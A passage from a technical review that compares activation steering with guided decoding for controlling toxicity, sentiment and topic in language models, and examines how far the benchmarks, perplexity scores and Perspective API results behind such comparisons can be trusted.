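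The seven behaviours tested in the CAA paper include sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusal, but not sentiment, toxicity or topic. Using CAA for those attributes requires new contrast pairs, and the result depends on the quality of those pairs.

CAA worked best at layer 13 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, an instruction-tuned model from Meta, and usually at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the 13-billion version. The vector from layer 13 also worked at other layers, and even better at some earlier ones, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that by this point the model has already used the relevant information. The drop may also be partly because the residual stream generally grows longer from layer to layer, so a vector of fixed length changes it proportionally less at later layers.

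### Refinements that appear in the benchmarks

Toxification Reversal, which some comparisons list as Self-Detoxify, computes its activation shift during generation. *DESTEIN* (Li, Jiang et al., 2024) describes the method as contrasting the model's activations under a positive and a negative prompt, and using the difference to steer away from toxicity. PREADD also compares a model with itself under different prompts, but it applies the difference to the logits rather than the activations.

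DeStein, the method of Li, Jiang and colleagues themselves, computes the vectors beforehand. It starts from pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts with the same meaning. The program discards pairs in which the model finds one text much more likely than the other, because such a pair may differ in fluency as well as toxicity. It then adds a short cue to each text, saying whether it is toxic, and averages the differences in activation to get a vector z for every attention head. During generation, each head's output h changes by

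h ← h + α · q · z

where q is the accuracy of a probe trained to separate toxic from non-toxic texts using that head. The control strength α is 0.38 for GPT-2 Large and 0.3 for larger models.

A probe that guesses at random still has an accuracy of about 0.5, so DeStein gives the least informative head at least half the weight of the best one. ITI gives all heads outside the top K a weight of zero. With α = 0.38 and q = 0.9, DeStein moves a head's output by about a third of the distance between the toxic and non-toxic averages. Its α of 0.38 and ITI's 15 are in different units, so comparing them doesn't show which method steers more strongly.

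GCAV, short for Generation with Concept Activation Vectors, calculates the size of the shift for each prompt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, train a probe at each layer on the activations for about 100 pairs of contrasting prompts. For an activation e, the probe gives a score s = w · e + b, and the logistic function turns the score into a probability that the output will have the attribute. The user chooses a target probability p₀, which corresponds to a target score s₀ = ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)). The steering vector is w scaled to length 1, and the smallest shift that reaches the target is

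ε = (s₀ − s) / ‖w‖

Suppose a toxicity probe gives a score of 2, which means a probability of 88%. The target is 50%, so s₀ = 0, and the weight vector has length 4. Then

ε = (0 − 2) / 4 = −0.5

Moving the activation by −0.5 along the steering vector changes the score by the required −0.5 × 4 = −2. A prompt with a score of 6 would get a shift of −1.5, and a prompt with a score of −1 would get none, since it already meets the target. To control several attributes together, a standard optimiser searches for the set of shifts with the smallest total size that meets every probe's target.

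GCAV makes the smallest shift in activations that reaches the probe's boundary. Because that boundary is flat, the shortest path to it is perpendicular, which is the direction of the probe's weights. In ITI, steering along this direction worked less well than steering along the mean difference, so the smallest change to the activations does not necessarily have the most effect on the text.

LiSeCo (Linear Semantic Control) uses the same formula but recalculates the shift for each new token. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) apply it at every layer after the eighth. Users can set a lower limit on the score as well as an upper one, and LiSeCo then shifts an activation only when its score falls outside that range.

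| Method | What it changes | Direction | Size of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | Residual stream, one layer, chosen positions | One pair of prompts | Fixed, tuned by trial |
| ITI | Selected heads, every generated token | Mean difference | α standard deviations |
| CAA | Residual stream, one layer, every position after the prompt | Mean difference over hundreds of pairs | Fixed multiplier |
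| DeStein | All heads | Mean difference | Fixed strength times probe accuracy |
| GCAV | Residual stream, selected layers | Probe weights | Calculated for each prompt |

### What a shift at the last layer does

Activation steering and guided decoding become almost the same operation if the program adds the vector after the last layer. With h as the final activation and W as the unembedding matrix, and ignoring the normalisation between them,

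(h + c · v) · W = h · W + c · (v · W)

The second term gives each token the same offset whatever the text. DExperts also adds an offset to each logit.

In the decoding example, the expert-to-anti-expert ratios for "great", "fine" and "awful" were 4, 1 and 0.25, so DExperts with α = 1 added ln 4, 0 and −ln 4 to their logits. A vector v with the same three offsets gives exactly the same probabilities of 0.65, 0.24 and 0.10. Doubling c has the same effect as doubling α.

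The two methods diverge when the prefix changes. After "The film was far from", praise requires a negative word, and an expert trained on positive reviews may well prefer "awful". Suppose its ratios are now reversed, and that the base model's probabilities happen to be the same as before:

| Next token | Base | Fixed vector, either prefix | Experts after "The film was" | Experts after "The film was far from" |
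|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| fine | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| awful | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

The fixed vector still favours "great", even though "great" makes the second sentence negative. In *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out that a fixed vector at this stage is equivalent to a soft blacklist, which makes some words less likely everywhere. The blacklist is also restricted, because in GPT-2 XL v has 1,600 numbers and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. An experimenter therefore can't choose every token's offset independently, and tokens with similar output embeddings get similar offsets.

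Normalisation, however, rescales the final activation, so the size of the offsets varies somewhat with the text. Because of this rescaling, the original activation also has less and less effect as c grows, until the model has nearly the same next-token distribution in every context.

If the program adds the vector at an earlier layer, a small shift changes the logits by approximately

c · v · J

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activations at that layer. After the last layer, J is simply W. Further down it depends on the text, so the same vector can raise "great" after one prefix and "awful" after another. This makes context-dependent control possible but does not guarantee it. The experts learned from labelled text which words are positive after which prefixes. A steering vector has no such training, and relies on the later layers to turn a general shift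 towards positivity into the right word.

### Methods between the two families

LM-Steer, the method of Han and colleagues, stays at the end of the model but makes the offsets depend on context. It replaces each token's output embedding eᵢ (that token's column of W) with eᵢ + ε · A · eᵢ, where A is a trained matrix and ε is the control strength. The token's logit becomes

h · eᵢ + ε · h · A · eᵢ

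Unlike the fixed offset above, the second term contains h, so it changes with the text. In practice, Han and colleagues leave the embeddings unchanged and get the same logits by adding a vector computed from h and A to the final activation. LM-Steer can therefore be accurately described as a linear change to the embeddings, a steering vector that varies with the text, or a re-weighting of the logits.

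Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts the matrix A so that texts with the attribute become more likely at +ε and texts without it become more likely at −ε. For GPT-2 Large, A has about 1.6 million entries. In the LM-Steer paper's tests on that model, a learned blacklist with fixed offsets controlled both toxicity and sentiment less well than LM-Steer did, which suggests that dependence on context is useful. The paper also proves that LM-Steer can convert any distribution over texts of limited length into any other, but this result is limited because the proof chooses the embeddings freely and needs roughly one dimension for every possible text.

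ITI is closely related to PPLM, which changes activations by following a classifier's gradient. Li, Patel and colleagues note that moving a head's output along its probe's weights is equivalent to one gradient step towards a higher probe score. A linear probe's gradient has the same direction for any activation, so an experimenter can compute it once in advance. PPLM's gradient passes back through several layers whose response depends on the text, so the program must recompute it for every token.

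SASA, from Ko and colleagues, uses an internal signal like ITI's but applies it to the logits. Its linear classifier divides the model's activations into a toxic and a non-toxic region. For each candidate token, SASA measures how far into the non-toxic region the text would be with that token appended, and favours the tokens that would put the text further in. SASA is a guided decoding method with an internal discriminator, and it can respond when a text starts to turn toxic.

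| Method | Source of the signal | Where it acts | Does the push depend on the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | The model's activations on contrast pairs | Residual stream, one middle layer | No, though its effect on the logits does |
| GCAV | Probes on the model's activations | Residual stream, selected layers | Yes, its size is set for each prompt |
| PPLM | A classifier on the model's activations, or a word list | Keys and values | Yes, at each token |
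| LM-Steer | A matrix trained on labelled text | Output embeddings | Yes, at each token |
| SASA | A linear classifier on the model's activations | Logits | Yes, at each token |
| DExperts | Two further language models | Logits | Yes, at each token |

The table suggests that it is more useful to group methods by whether they reassess the text at each token than by whether they change activations or logits. DExperts, SASA and PPLM adjust their intervention in response to the text at each token, while ITI, CAA and DeStein apply a shift that the experimenter fixed beforehand. GCAV and LiSeCo steer activations but also reassess the text at each token. Like guided decoding, they can therefore leave acceptable text alone, but they depend on a classifier being right.

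### Does steering really need no discriminator?

Supporters of activation steering often present it as a way to avoid outside models, which is accurate for the generation stage but not necessarily for the preparation. Li, Jiang and colleagues, for example, say that DeStein works without fine-tuning or auxiliary models, and their results table separates it from GeDi and DExperts for this reason.

To build DeStein's contrast pairs, Li, Jiang and colleagues generated 10,000 texts with GPT-2 Large and scored them with the Perspective API, an online toxicity classifier. They kept the 500 most toxic and had GPT-4, a much stronger model, rewrite each one without the toxicity. The Perspective API is a discriminator, and its scores help determine the direction of the steering vector. Li, Jiang and colleagues also use it to score the steered model's outputs, so part of DeStein's success could come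 from matching this particular classifier's definition of toxicity.

GPT-4 was instructed to make its rewrites "non-toxic, respectful, and positive", so the two halves of a pair are likely to differ in politeness and sentiment as well as toxicity. The vector therefore probably shifts all three.

Other steering methods get their labels in different ways:

- Cheng and Amo Alonso scored about 30,000 texts per attribute with existing toxicity and sentiment classifiers, and trained LiSeCo's probes to predict those scores.
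- For topic control with GCAV, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 prompts on the chosen topic, and used GPT-4 for the contrasting ones.
- Panickssery and colleagues used mostly existing question sets, but generated the questions on hallucination and refusal with GPT-4.

Activation addition comes closest to working without a discriminator, since a person only has to think of two words. But someone still has to choose the layer and control strength, which requires a way to tell which settings produce more of the attribute. If they use a classifier for this, it affects the choice of settings but doesn't run during generation.

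Guided decoding does not always need much more labelled text than steering. DExperts still lowered toxicity with about 650 toxic comments, not many more than the 500 that DeStein starts from. The methods differ more reliably in when they run outside models. DeStein uses Perspective and GPT-4 only once, to prepare its contrast pairs, whereas DExperts runs its two extra language models for every token it generates. Steering can also use models that would be hard to use in guided decoding. GPT-4 has a different vocabulary from GPT-2 and does not expose its full logits, but it can still write one side of a contrast pair.

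### Do accurate probes show where to steer?

If a language model already contains something like a sentiment classifier and uses it to choose words, steering should work best in the layers where that classifier is easiest to read. Zhang and colleagues found results consistent with this when they used GCAV to control sentiment in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. They applied it to six groups of layers in turn, from layers 0–5 to layers 25–30. The success rate peaked after the tenth layer and then declined, and from about the fifth layer onwards it followed the accuracy of the probes.

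This is useful practical advice, since testing a probe takes much less work than generating and scoring texts at every layer, but it is weak evidence about how the model generates text. GCAV takes both the direction and the size of its shift from the probe, so a poor probe will produce poor steering regardless of what the model uses. A shift near the end also leaves few layers to adapt the rest of the text to it, so its effect may shrink for reasons unrelated to sentiment. The experiment covers only one attribute in one model and compares only six groups of layers.

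Other results show that steering can be weak at layers where probes are accurate. Cheng and Amo Alonso's probes became accurate at around layer 8 and mostly stayed accurate in later layers, but the CAA vector lost most of its effect from about layer 17. The models and attributes differ, but the most likely explanation is that information can remain easy to detect after the model has finished using it.

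Wang and colleagues compared ITI's ranking of attention heads by probe accuracy with a ranking by each head's estimated causal importance for toxicity. The estimate comes from a statistical model meant to correct for what the heads have in common, such as the topic and style of the text. The causal ranking gave lower average toxicity in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, so the heads with the most accurate probes were apparently not the best to shift. However, some differences were small compared with the variation between runs, and the causal estimate relies on recorded activations instead of experiments on each head.

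LiSeCo offers the most direct test of whether the model relies on the same information as the probes, because it forces the probe scores into a chosen range. Cheng and Amo Alonso confirmed that the scores ended up where the formula put them. Lower target scores led to fewer toxic or negative texts, but even the most extreme targets did not eliminate them, and toxicity responded over a narrower range than sentiment. The directions that the probes found do influence what the model writes, as Tigges and colleagues had already seen for sentiment, but the model must also draw on information that the probes miss.

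## What do the benchmarks measure, and how far can their scores be trusted?

In most published comparisons of steering and guided decoding, experimenters collect a few thousand text openings, continue them with each method, and run automatic classifiers on the results. The scores therefore depend on the openings, the number of continuations and the classifier, as well as on the methods.

### Prompts for toxicity, sentiment and topic

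RealToxicityPrompts (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) is the standard test set for toxicity. Its creators took sentences from web pages linked from Reddit and scored them with the Perspective API, the toxicity classifier run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. They drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of its 0-to-1 scale, then cut every sentence in half. The first half, about 12 tokens long on average, is the prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts score above 0.5 and count as toxic.

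Few experimenters use all 100,000 prompts. About one in five prompts in a random sample is toxic. Liu and colleagues instead used 10,000 non-toxic prompts, to test whether a model produces toxic text even when the prompt is not toxic. A "challenging" subset contains about 1,200 prompts for which each of five uncontrolled models wrote at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9. Many of these prompts are toxic themselves. Others end with an opening quotation mark or a phrase like "full of", which makes an insult a likely continuation.

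Toxicity scores depend heavily on which subset of prompts is used. With 25 continuations per prompt, GPT-2 Small produced at least one toxic text for 88% of toxic prompts and 48% of non-toxic ones. Gehman and colleagues selected the challenging prompts using GPT-2 and other models of its time, so these prompts are especially hard for those models. When Saglam and Kalogerias sampled three continuations per challenging prompt, GPT-2 Large produced something toxic for 64% of the prompts and the much newer Qwen3-4B for 30%. Part of that gap may come from how the prompts were selected.

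For sentiment, Liu and colleagues collected 100,000 prompts from the same web corpus and had GPT-2 Large continue each one 25 times. A sentiment classifier labelled the continuations, and the labels determined the type of prompt:

- neutral: 12 or 13 positive continuations (5,000 prompts)
- negative: no positive continuations (2,500 prompts)
- positive: 24 or 25 positive continuations (2,500 prompts)

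The hardest tests are to continue negative prompts positively and positive prompts negatively. A prompt counts as negative if GPT-2 Large tends to continue it negatively, so the same prompt may be neutral for Llama. Chance also affects which prompts are selected, because a prompt that leads to positive text 5% of the time still has a 28% chance of producing 25 negative continuations in a row. Plain GPT-2 scores exactly 0% on the negative prompts, probably because Liu and colleagues reused the continuations that were used to select them. It would probably score slightly higher on fresh samples, so a small part of each method's gain on these prompts may be luck.

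Another sentiment test gives the model the start of an IMDb film review and asks for a continuation with the opposite sentiment. This can hide a common side effect, drifting off topic. For example, Liu and colleagues' sentiment experts, when used on their own, tended to drift towards films whatever the prompt. That would be an obvious fault in a continuation of a web prompt about farming, but nobody would notice it in a film review.

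Topic tests use prompts of a few words that leave the subject open. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 instructions such as "Describe a place" and "Tell a story", and tried to bring 60 concepts into the answers, from carrots to chemistry. Such prompts make it easy to introduce a topic, but they don't test whether a method can change the subject of a text that already has one.

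### What the scores mean

| Score | Definition |
|---|---|
| Success rate | Share of continuations that a classifier labels with the wanted attribute |
| Expected maximum toxicity | Highest toxicity score among a prompt's continuations, averaged over prompts |
| Toxicity probability | Share of prompts with at least one continuation above 0.5 |
| Perplexity | How improbable a scoring model finds the text, per token |
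| Distinct n-grams (Dist-n) | Number of different runs of n tokens, divided by the length of the text |
| Relevance | How well the continuation fits the prompt |

For a text of n tokens, the formula for perplexity is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σₜ log P(xₜ | earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 25 means that the scoring model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 25 equally likely tokens.

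Liu and colleagues measured relevance by asking people which of two continuations followed more naturally from the prompt. An automatic alternative is to turn the prompt and the continuation into vectors with a separate embedding model and calculate their similarity. This measures shared subject matter. In an example from Macocco and colleagues, a model answered "Describe a sound" with a dictionary-style definition of sound. The similarity was 0.66, although the model had not described any particular sound. Their example of a real story about a journey scored 0.33.

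### The number of samples

Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability both take the worst of several continuations, so both rise when an experimenter samples more. If every continuation has the same independent chance p of being toxic, then with k samples

toxicity probability = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Toxic share of continuations | 3 samples | 10 samples | 25 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 5% | 12% |
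| 2% | 6% | 18% | 40% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 93% |

A model that writes toxic text 2% of the time thus has a toxicity probability of 40% in a paper that uses 25 samples and 6% in one that uses 3. The sample count also changes how large an improvement looks. If a method cuts the toxic share from 10% to 2%, toxicity probability falls by almost four fifths with 3 samples. With 25 samples it falls by a little more than half, because the uncontrolled model's toxicity probability is already close to 100%.

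In practice, some prompts are more likely than others to lead to toxic text. If 2% of prompts always did and the rest never did, toxicity probability would be 2% at any sample count. Real test sets lie between this extreme and equal risk for every prompt, so the formula can't convert one paper's score into another's. The share of continuations that are toxic avoids this problem because, on average, it doesn't change with the number of samples.

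When GPT-2 generates text without a prompt, its expected maximum toxicity rises from 0.44 over 25 samples to 0.65 over 100. Gehman and colleagues compared detoxification methods using 25 samples per prompt for most methods but only 10 for PPLM, which was very slow. PPLM had the lowest toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts, at 17%, compared with 23% for a model with extra training on non-toxic text. With 25 samples, PPLM's figure could easily have been above 23%, though it would have reached its ceiling of 37% only if all prompts were equally risky.

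Toxicity scores also depend on the sampling temperature. On the challenging prompts, Saglam and Kalogerias measured a toxicity probability of 64% for GPT-2 Large with 3 samples at temperature 0.1, where the samples are often near-copies of each other, and 99% with 25 samples at temperature 1. Temperature can even determine whether a method appears to work. SASA, at a strength of 100, reduced the toxicity probability from 64% to 62% in the first setup and from 99% to 44% in the second. They explain that at low temperature one token is so much more likely than the others that SASA's adjustments seldom change which one the program draws.

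### Why repetitive text gets a good perplexity

Perplexity is the usual check that a method has not damaged the text. Macocco and colleagues tested how reliable this check is. They ran base and instruction-tuned versions of four models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, both without control and with five methods: prompting, fine-tuning, ITI, CAA and Linear AcT, which transforms activations with a learned linear function. For each combination of concept, model and method, they generated 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens. A larger language model, OLMo2-32B, then rated each text from 0 to 2 for fluency, presence of the concept and how well it followed the instruction.

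To check these ratings, the researchers scored 1,200 of the texts themselves without knowing where each came from. Their agreement with the model, measured by weighted kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.78 for presence of the concept, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for following the instruction. For fluency, the model and the human rater gave the same score in 1,004 cases and opposite scores in only 15. The human raters agreed better with each other, with an average kappa of 0.82 across the three criteria on 30 shared texts. The fluency ratings are therefore usable but noisy. Agreement on following the instruction was low mainly because the model, unlike the human raters, gave full marks to answers that merely elaborated on the prompt, such as a definition of "belief" in response to "Explain a belief".

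Macocco and colleagues then averaged the scores for each of the 48 model-method combinations and compared the rankings. Perplexity had a rank correlation of 0 with fluency, while type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81. One steered model repeated "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. The sentence has ten words, six of them different, so its ratio is 0.6, and writing it twice halves the ratio to 0.3.

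Repetition has the opposite effect on perplexity. Suppose a scoring model gives each token of a ten-token sentence a probability of 0.1, for a perplexity of 10. If the text then repeats the sentence four times, the scoring model soon recognises the pattern and might give each repeated token a probability of 0.9. The perplexity of the whole text drops to 1.7, although the text has become much worse. Some of the researchers' own examples show the same thing:

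| Text | Perplexity | Similarity to "carrot" |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of a story about a young rabbit | 17.5 | 0.22 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.2 | 0.54 |
| "Carrots are carrot", many times over | 4.3 | 0.60 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.3 | 0.70 |

The repetitive text has the best perplexity of the four. It also scores higher for topic than the sensible sentences about carrots, so a method that keeps repeating the topic word can score better on both measures. The question in the last row is grammatical, but "carrot" appears where a reader would not expect it, and in a text of only seven words this raises the perplexity considerably.

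Perplexity may still carry information despite the correlation of 0. Rank correlation only detects a steady rise or fall, and both ends of the perplexity scale are ambiguous, since low perplexity can mean plain or repetitive text and high perplexity can mean nonsense or an elaborate style. The instruction-tuned models also tended to write shorter, more varied texts with higher perplexity, and their fluency ratings were high. Pooling them with the base models may have hidden a relationship within each group. The study also didn't include guided decoding, whose failures may look different. PPLM, for example, occasionally produced degenerate outputs that raised its perplexity.

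Macocco and colleagues allow that perplexity may still be suitable for comparing models, though not for judging single texts. This seems generous to perplexity, since the correlation of 0 they found was between averages. They also doubt whether type-token ratio would pick up subtler damage than the crude repetition they saw. The ratio ignores word order, so "Tomatoes need sun water good grow" gets a perfect score of 1. They tested only a few fairly small models, mostly with concrete concepts instead of styles or behaviours.

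Perplexity also depends on the scoring model. Saglam and Kalogerias scored each model's text with a larger model from the same family and got perplexities of 3.5 for Llama 3.1-8B and 4.3 for Qwen3-4B. When Qwen3-14B scored both, Llama's perplexity rose to 4.5 and Qwen's fell to 4.1, reversing their order. They prefer same-family scorers because models assign lower perplexity to text from their own family. But this means Llama and Qwen are scored by different models, so perplexities can be safely compared only within a family.

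### The Perspective API

Nearly every toxicity score in this literature comes from one classifier, the Perspective API. Gehman and colleagues rated 100 GPT-2 texts by hand and agreed with the API on 80% of them, compared with 88% for web documents. Scoring each prompt by the worst of its 25 samples magnifies such errors. If the API wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, a model that never wrote anything toxic would still have a toxicity probability of 22%.

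Perspective API's errors also follow a pattern. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the API. The API tends to overrate the toxicity of African-American English and of text about LGBTQ people, and to miss hatred that uses no offensive words. A control method could therefore improve its score by not mentioning minorities, and would get little credit for avoiding politely worded hatred.

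Jigsaw has also retrained the classifier repeatedly, often without an announcement. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 and found that the number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. The toxicity score for "Are you developing an IoT product" had dropped from 0.78 to 0.02, while some profanity in slang spelling, previously rated harmless, was now rated toxic. They also rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that was about six months old. When the models were ranked by their share of toxic continuations, 24 changed rank, and one from OpenAI rose from 35th to 23rd.

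This biases comparisons in favour of new methods. Later versions of the API were mostly more lenient, so a paper that scores its own outputs today and copies its baselines from an older paper will tend to find an improvement. The 2022 paper on UDDIA, a detoxification method, copied its baseline scores from Liu and colleagues. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts a few months after publication, UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.332 to 0.236. The baselines' scores fell too, and UDDIA compared less favourably with them than in the published results. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore all old outputs with the current version, and to treat scores as outdated if the outputs are not public. Saglam and Kalogerias went further and reran all their baselines.

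Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the Perspective API's last day and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. After that, nobody will be able to score a new method's outputs with it. Hartmann and colleagues have preserved a record of how it rated existing text by publishing its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or classifiers with public weights and fixed versions. Anyone comparing a 2027 method with DExperts will have to score both with another classifier, and run DExperts again if its old outputs don't suit the new test.

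### When the guiding and scoring classifiers are alike

A method can learn to satisfy a classifier without producing the attribute the classifier is meant to detect. The risk is greatest when the same classifier guides the text and scores it. Saglam and Kalogerias's TIDE stops adjusting a prompt once the Perspective API rates the continuation below 0.5. Its toxicity probability of 0.3% on GPT-2 Large is measured with the same API and threshold, so the result mostly confirms that the search reached its stopping threshold.

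Saglam and Kalogerias therefore scored the texts again with Detoxify, an open-source classifier, and compared TIDE with RAD at a similar perplexity:

| Model | TIDE, Perspective | RAD, Perspective | TIDE, Detoxify | RAD, Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.156 | 0.209 | 0.114 | 0.121 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.151 | 0.206 | 0.112 | 0.145 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.184 | 0.194 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.144 | 0.275 | 0.091 | 0.237 |

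When Detoxify does the scoring, TIDE keeps its lead in average maximum toxicity, but the lead shrinks on three of the four models and almost disappears on GPT-2 Large. Some of its advantage there was probably specific to the Perspective API. The Detoxify scores may in turn favour RAD, because Detoxify and RAD's reward model were both trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions.

A method and the classifier that scores it can also overlap in their training labels. Liu and colleagues trained the DExperts toxicity models on comments labelled by people, although Hartmann and colleagues list DExperts among the methods that learned from Perspective's scores. The comments came from a competition run by Jigsaw, which also develops Perspective, so the models and the API probably reflect similar definitions of toxicity. For sentiment, the scoring classifier was trained on the same Stanford film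 reviews as the DExperts models, but GeDi was not. This could have given DExperts an unfair advantage, but GeDi did slightly worse when Liu and colleagues retrained it on the Stanford reviews.

Using one classifier for guidance and another for scoring reduces the problem. *Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding* (Coroi, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, does this with Detoxify and the Perspective API, but the two are still related because of Detoxify's training data.

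Human raters provide a more independent check, though they often answer a different question. In Liu and colleagues' automatic evaluation, toxicity probability fell from 52% for GPT-2 to 13% for DExperts, but their human raters called the DExperts text less toxic only 10% more often than the reverse. These results are compatible because the raters compared randomly chosen continuations, most of which were presumably harmless with either method, while toxicity probability depends on the most toxic of 25 continuations.

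### Reading a comparison at matched perplexity

Because control strength trades fluency for control, most methods have a curve of possible results, of which a typical results table shows one point. Saglam and Kalogerias ran RAD at six strengths and several other methods at one each. These are some of their results for GPT-2 Large on the challenging prompts, sorted by perplexity:

| Method | Perplexity | Average maximum toxicity |
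|---|---|---|
| No control | 4.13 | 0.591 |
| DExperts | 4.18 | 0.527 |
| RAD, β = 10 | 4.39 | 0.419 |
| RAD, β = 50 | 5.50 | 0.209 |
| RAD, β = 75 | 6.25 | 0.159 |
| Toxification Reversal | 6.63 | 0.334 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 7.21 | 0.134 |
| GeDi | 7.46 | 0.297 |
| DeStein | 8.72 | 0.116 |
| RAD, β = 300 | 19.46 | 0.070 |

If RAD appeared only at β = 50, a supporter of activation steering could point out that DeStein has little more than half its toxicity, and a critic that DeStein's perplexity is nearly 60% higher. Both would be right, and neither would know which method is better. The fair question is how toxic RAD's text would be at DeStein's perplexity of 8.72. That lies between β = 100 and β = 300, about 12% of the way from 7.21 to 19.46. Moving the same 12% of the way from 0.134 to 0.070 gives

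0.134 − 0.12 × (0.134 − 0.070) ≈ 0.126

DeStein's toxicity of 0.116 is slightly lower. A straight line between two distant points probably overstates RAD's toxicity, though, because RAD's curve flattens as perplexity rises. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale gives RAD 0.122, so the two methods are about level here. Running RAD at a strength between 100 and 300 would give a more reliable comparison than either estimate.

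RAD at β = 100 has lower toxicity and lower perplexity than GeDi, and RAD at β = 75 has lower values of both than Toxification Reversal, so neither comparison needs interpolation. DExperts has the highest toxicity of the controlled models, but it is no more toxic than RAD's curve at the same perplexity. A line from the uncontrolled model to RAD at β = 10 gives a toxicity of about 0.56 at a perplexity of 4.18, where DExperts scores 0.527. DExperts was steering very weakly under these conditions, and the table doesn't show how it would perform with a higher α.

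Comparisons are also harder to trust when some methods run at default settings. Saglam and Kalogerias tuned TIDE on about 100 highly toxic prompts from the same dataset, but left DExperts, GeDi and DeStein at defaults that their developers had chosen for other conditions. Mismatched settings also complicate the first comparison of activation addition with guided decoding.

Comparing methods at matched perplexity is unreliable if one of them repeats itself. In Liu and colleagues' toxicity test, the anti-expert-only version of DExperts appears to beat GeDi, with a lower expected maximum toxicity (0.352 against 0.363) and a lower perplexity (52 against 60). But its Dist-3 was 0.73, compared with 0.83 for GeDi and 0.85 for plain GPT-2, which means it reused three-token phrases more often. This repetition may partly explain its lower perplexity.

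## Did activation addition outperform guided decoding when it was introduced?

In *Activation Addition* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues first tested the method, mostly by steering GPT-2 XL towards the topic of weddings. They did not claim that it outperformed guided decoding. The October 2024 version of the paper did, reporting state-of-the-art results for reducing toxicity and for turning negative text positive. A later version, prepared for the 2025 ICLR conference and retitled *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, withdrew the claim.

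### The October 2024 scores

For toxicity, Turner and colleagues steered OPT-6.7B and the newer LLaMA-3-8B with the "Love" minus "Hate" vector and had them continue 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They measured average toxicity with the Perspective API, perplexity with an OpenAI model, and relevance as the similarity between prompt and continuation. They copied the scores for guided decoding and prompting from other papers.

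| Method | Base model | Toxicity | Perplexity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | OPT | 0.134 | 8.9 | 0.369 |
| Activation addition | OPT | 0.112 | 13.8 | 0.329 |
| PREADD-D | OPT | 0.122 | 56.6 | 0.326 |
| FUDGE | OPT | 0.128 | 22.1 | 0.329 |
| PREADD-S | OPT | 0.134 | 51.7 | 0.290 |
| Prompt forbidding toxicity | OPT | 0.200 | 54.3 | 0.294 |
| Air-Decoding | GPT-2 Medium | 0.185 | 48.3 | not given |
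| No control | LLaMA-3 | 0.114 | 6.3 | 0.391 |
| Activation addition | LLaMA-3 | 0.108 | 6.7 | 0.365 |

PREADD-S uses one handwritten prefix for every prompt, while PREADD-D picks the sentence most similar to the prompt from a bank of 1,000 toxic ones. On OPT, activation addition has 8% lower toxicity than PREADD-D and a quarter of its perplexity. The LLaMA-3 rows don't help compare the two approaches, because LLaMA-3 without steering already has lower toxicity than every guided decoding method in the table.

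For sentiment, Turner and colleagues continued 1,000 IMDb reviews and counted how often the continuation had the opposite sentiment to the prompt:

| Method | Base model | Positive to negative | Perplexity | Negative to positive | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | OPT | 0.175 | 8.95 | 0.445 | 9.38 |
| Activation addition | OPT | 0.432 | 24.2 | 0.564 | 20.95 |
| FUDGE | OPT | 0.532 | 25.1 | 0.551 | 22.7 |
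| PREADD-S | OPT | 0.631 | 68.4 | 0.624 | 67.1 |
| No control | LLaMA-3 | 0.138 | 5.8 | 0.417 | 6.09 |
| Activation addition | LLaMA-3 | 0.268 | 8.6 | 0.669 | 15.2 |

The state-of-the-art claim for sentiment depends on comparing activation addition on LLaMA-3 (0.669) with PREADD-S on OPT (0.624). On OPT, where all the methods were tested, PREADD-S has the higher success rate in both directions, though its perplexity is about three times as high. Turner and colleagues write that only one method beats activation addition at turning positive sentiment negative, and that this comes with poor fluency. But in their table FUDGE also beats it, succeeding in 53% of cases against 43%, at almost the same perplexity.

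### Gains over each method's own baseline

Pei and colleagues, who produced the FUDGE and PREADD scores, also ran OPT without control. They measured a toxicity of 0.152, while Turner and colleagues measured 0.134. This difference of 0.018 is larger than activation addition's 0.010 lead over PREADD-D, so it is safer to compare each method with the uncontrolled model from its own experiment. For sentiment, Pei and colleagues' baselines were 0.168 from positive to negative and 0.141 from negative to positive.

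| Method | Change in toxicity | Positive to negative | Negative to positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition, OPT | −16% | +26 points | +12 points |
| Activation addition, LLaMA-3 | −5% | +13 points | +25 points |
| FUDGE, OPT | −16% | +36 points | +41 points |
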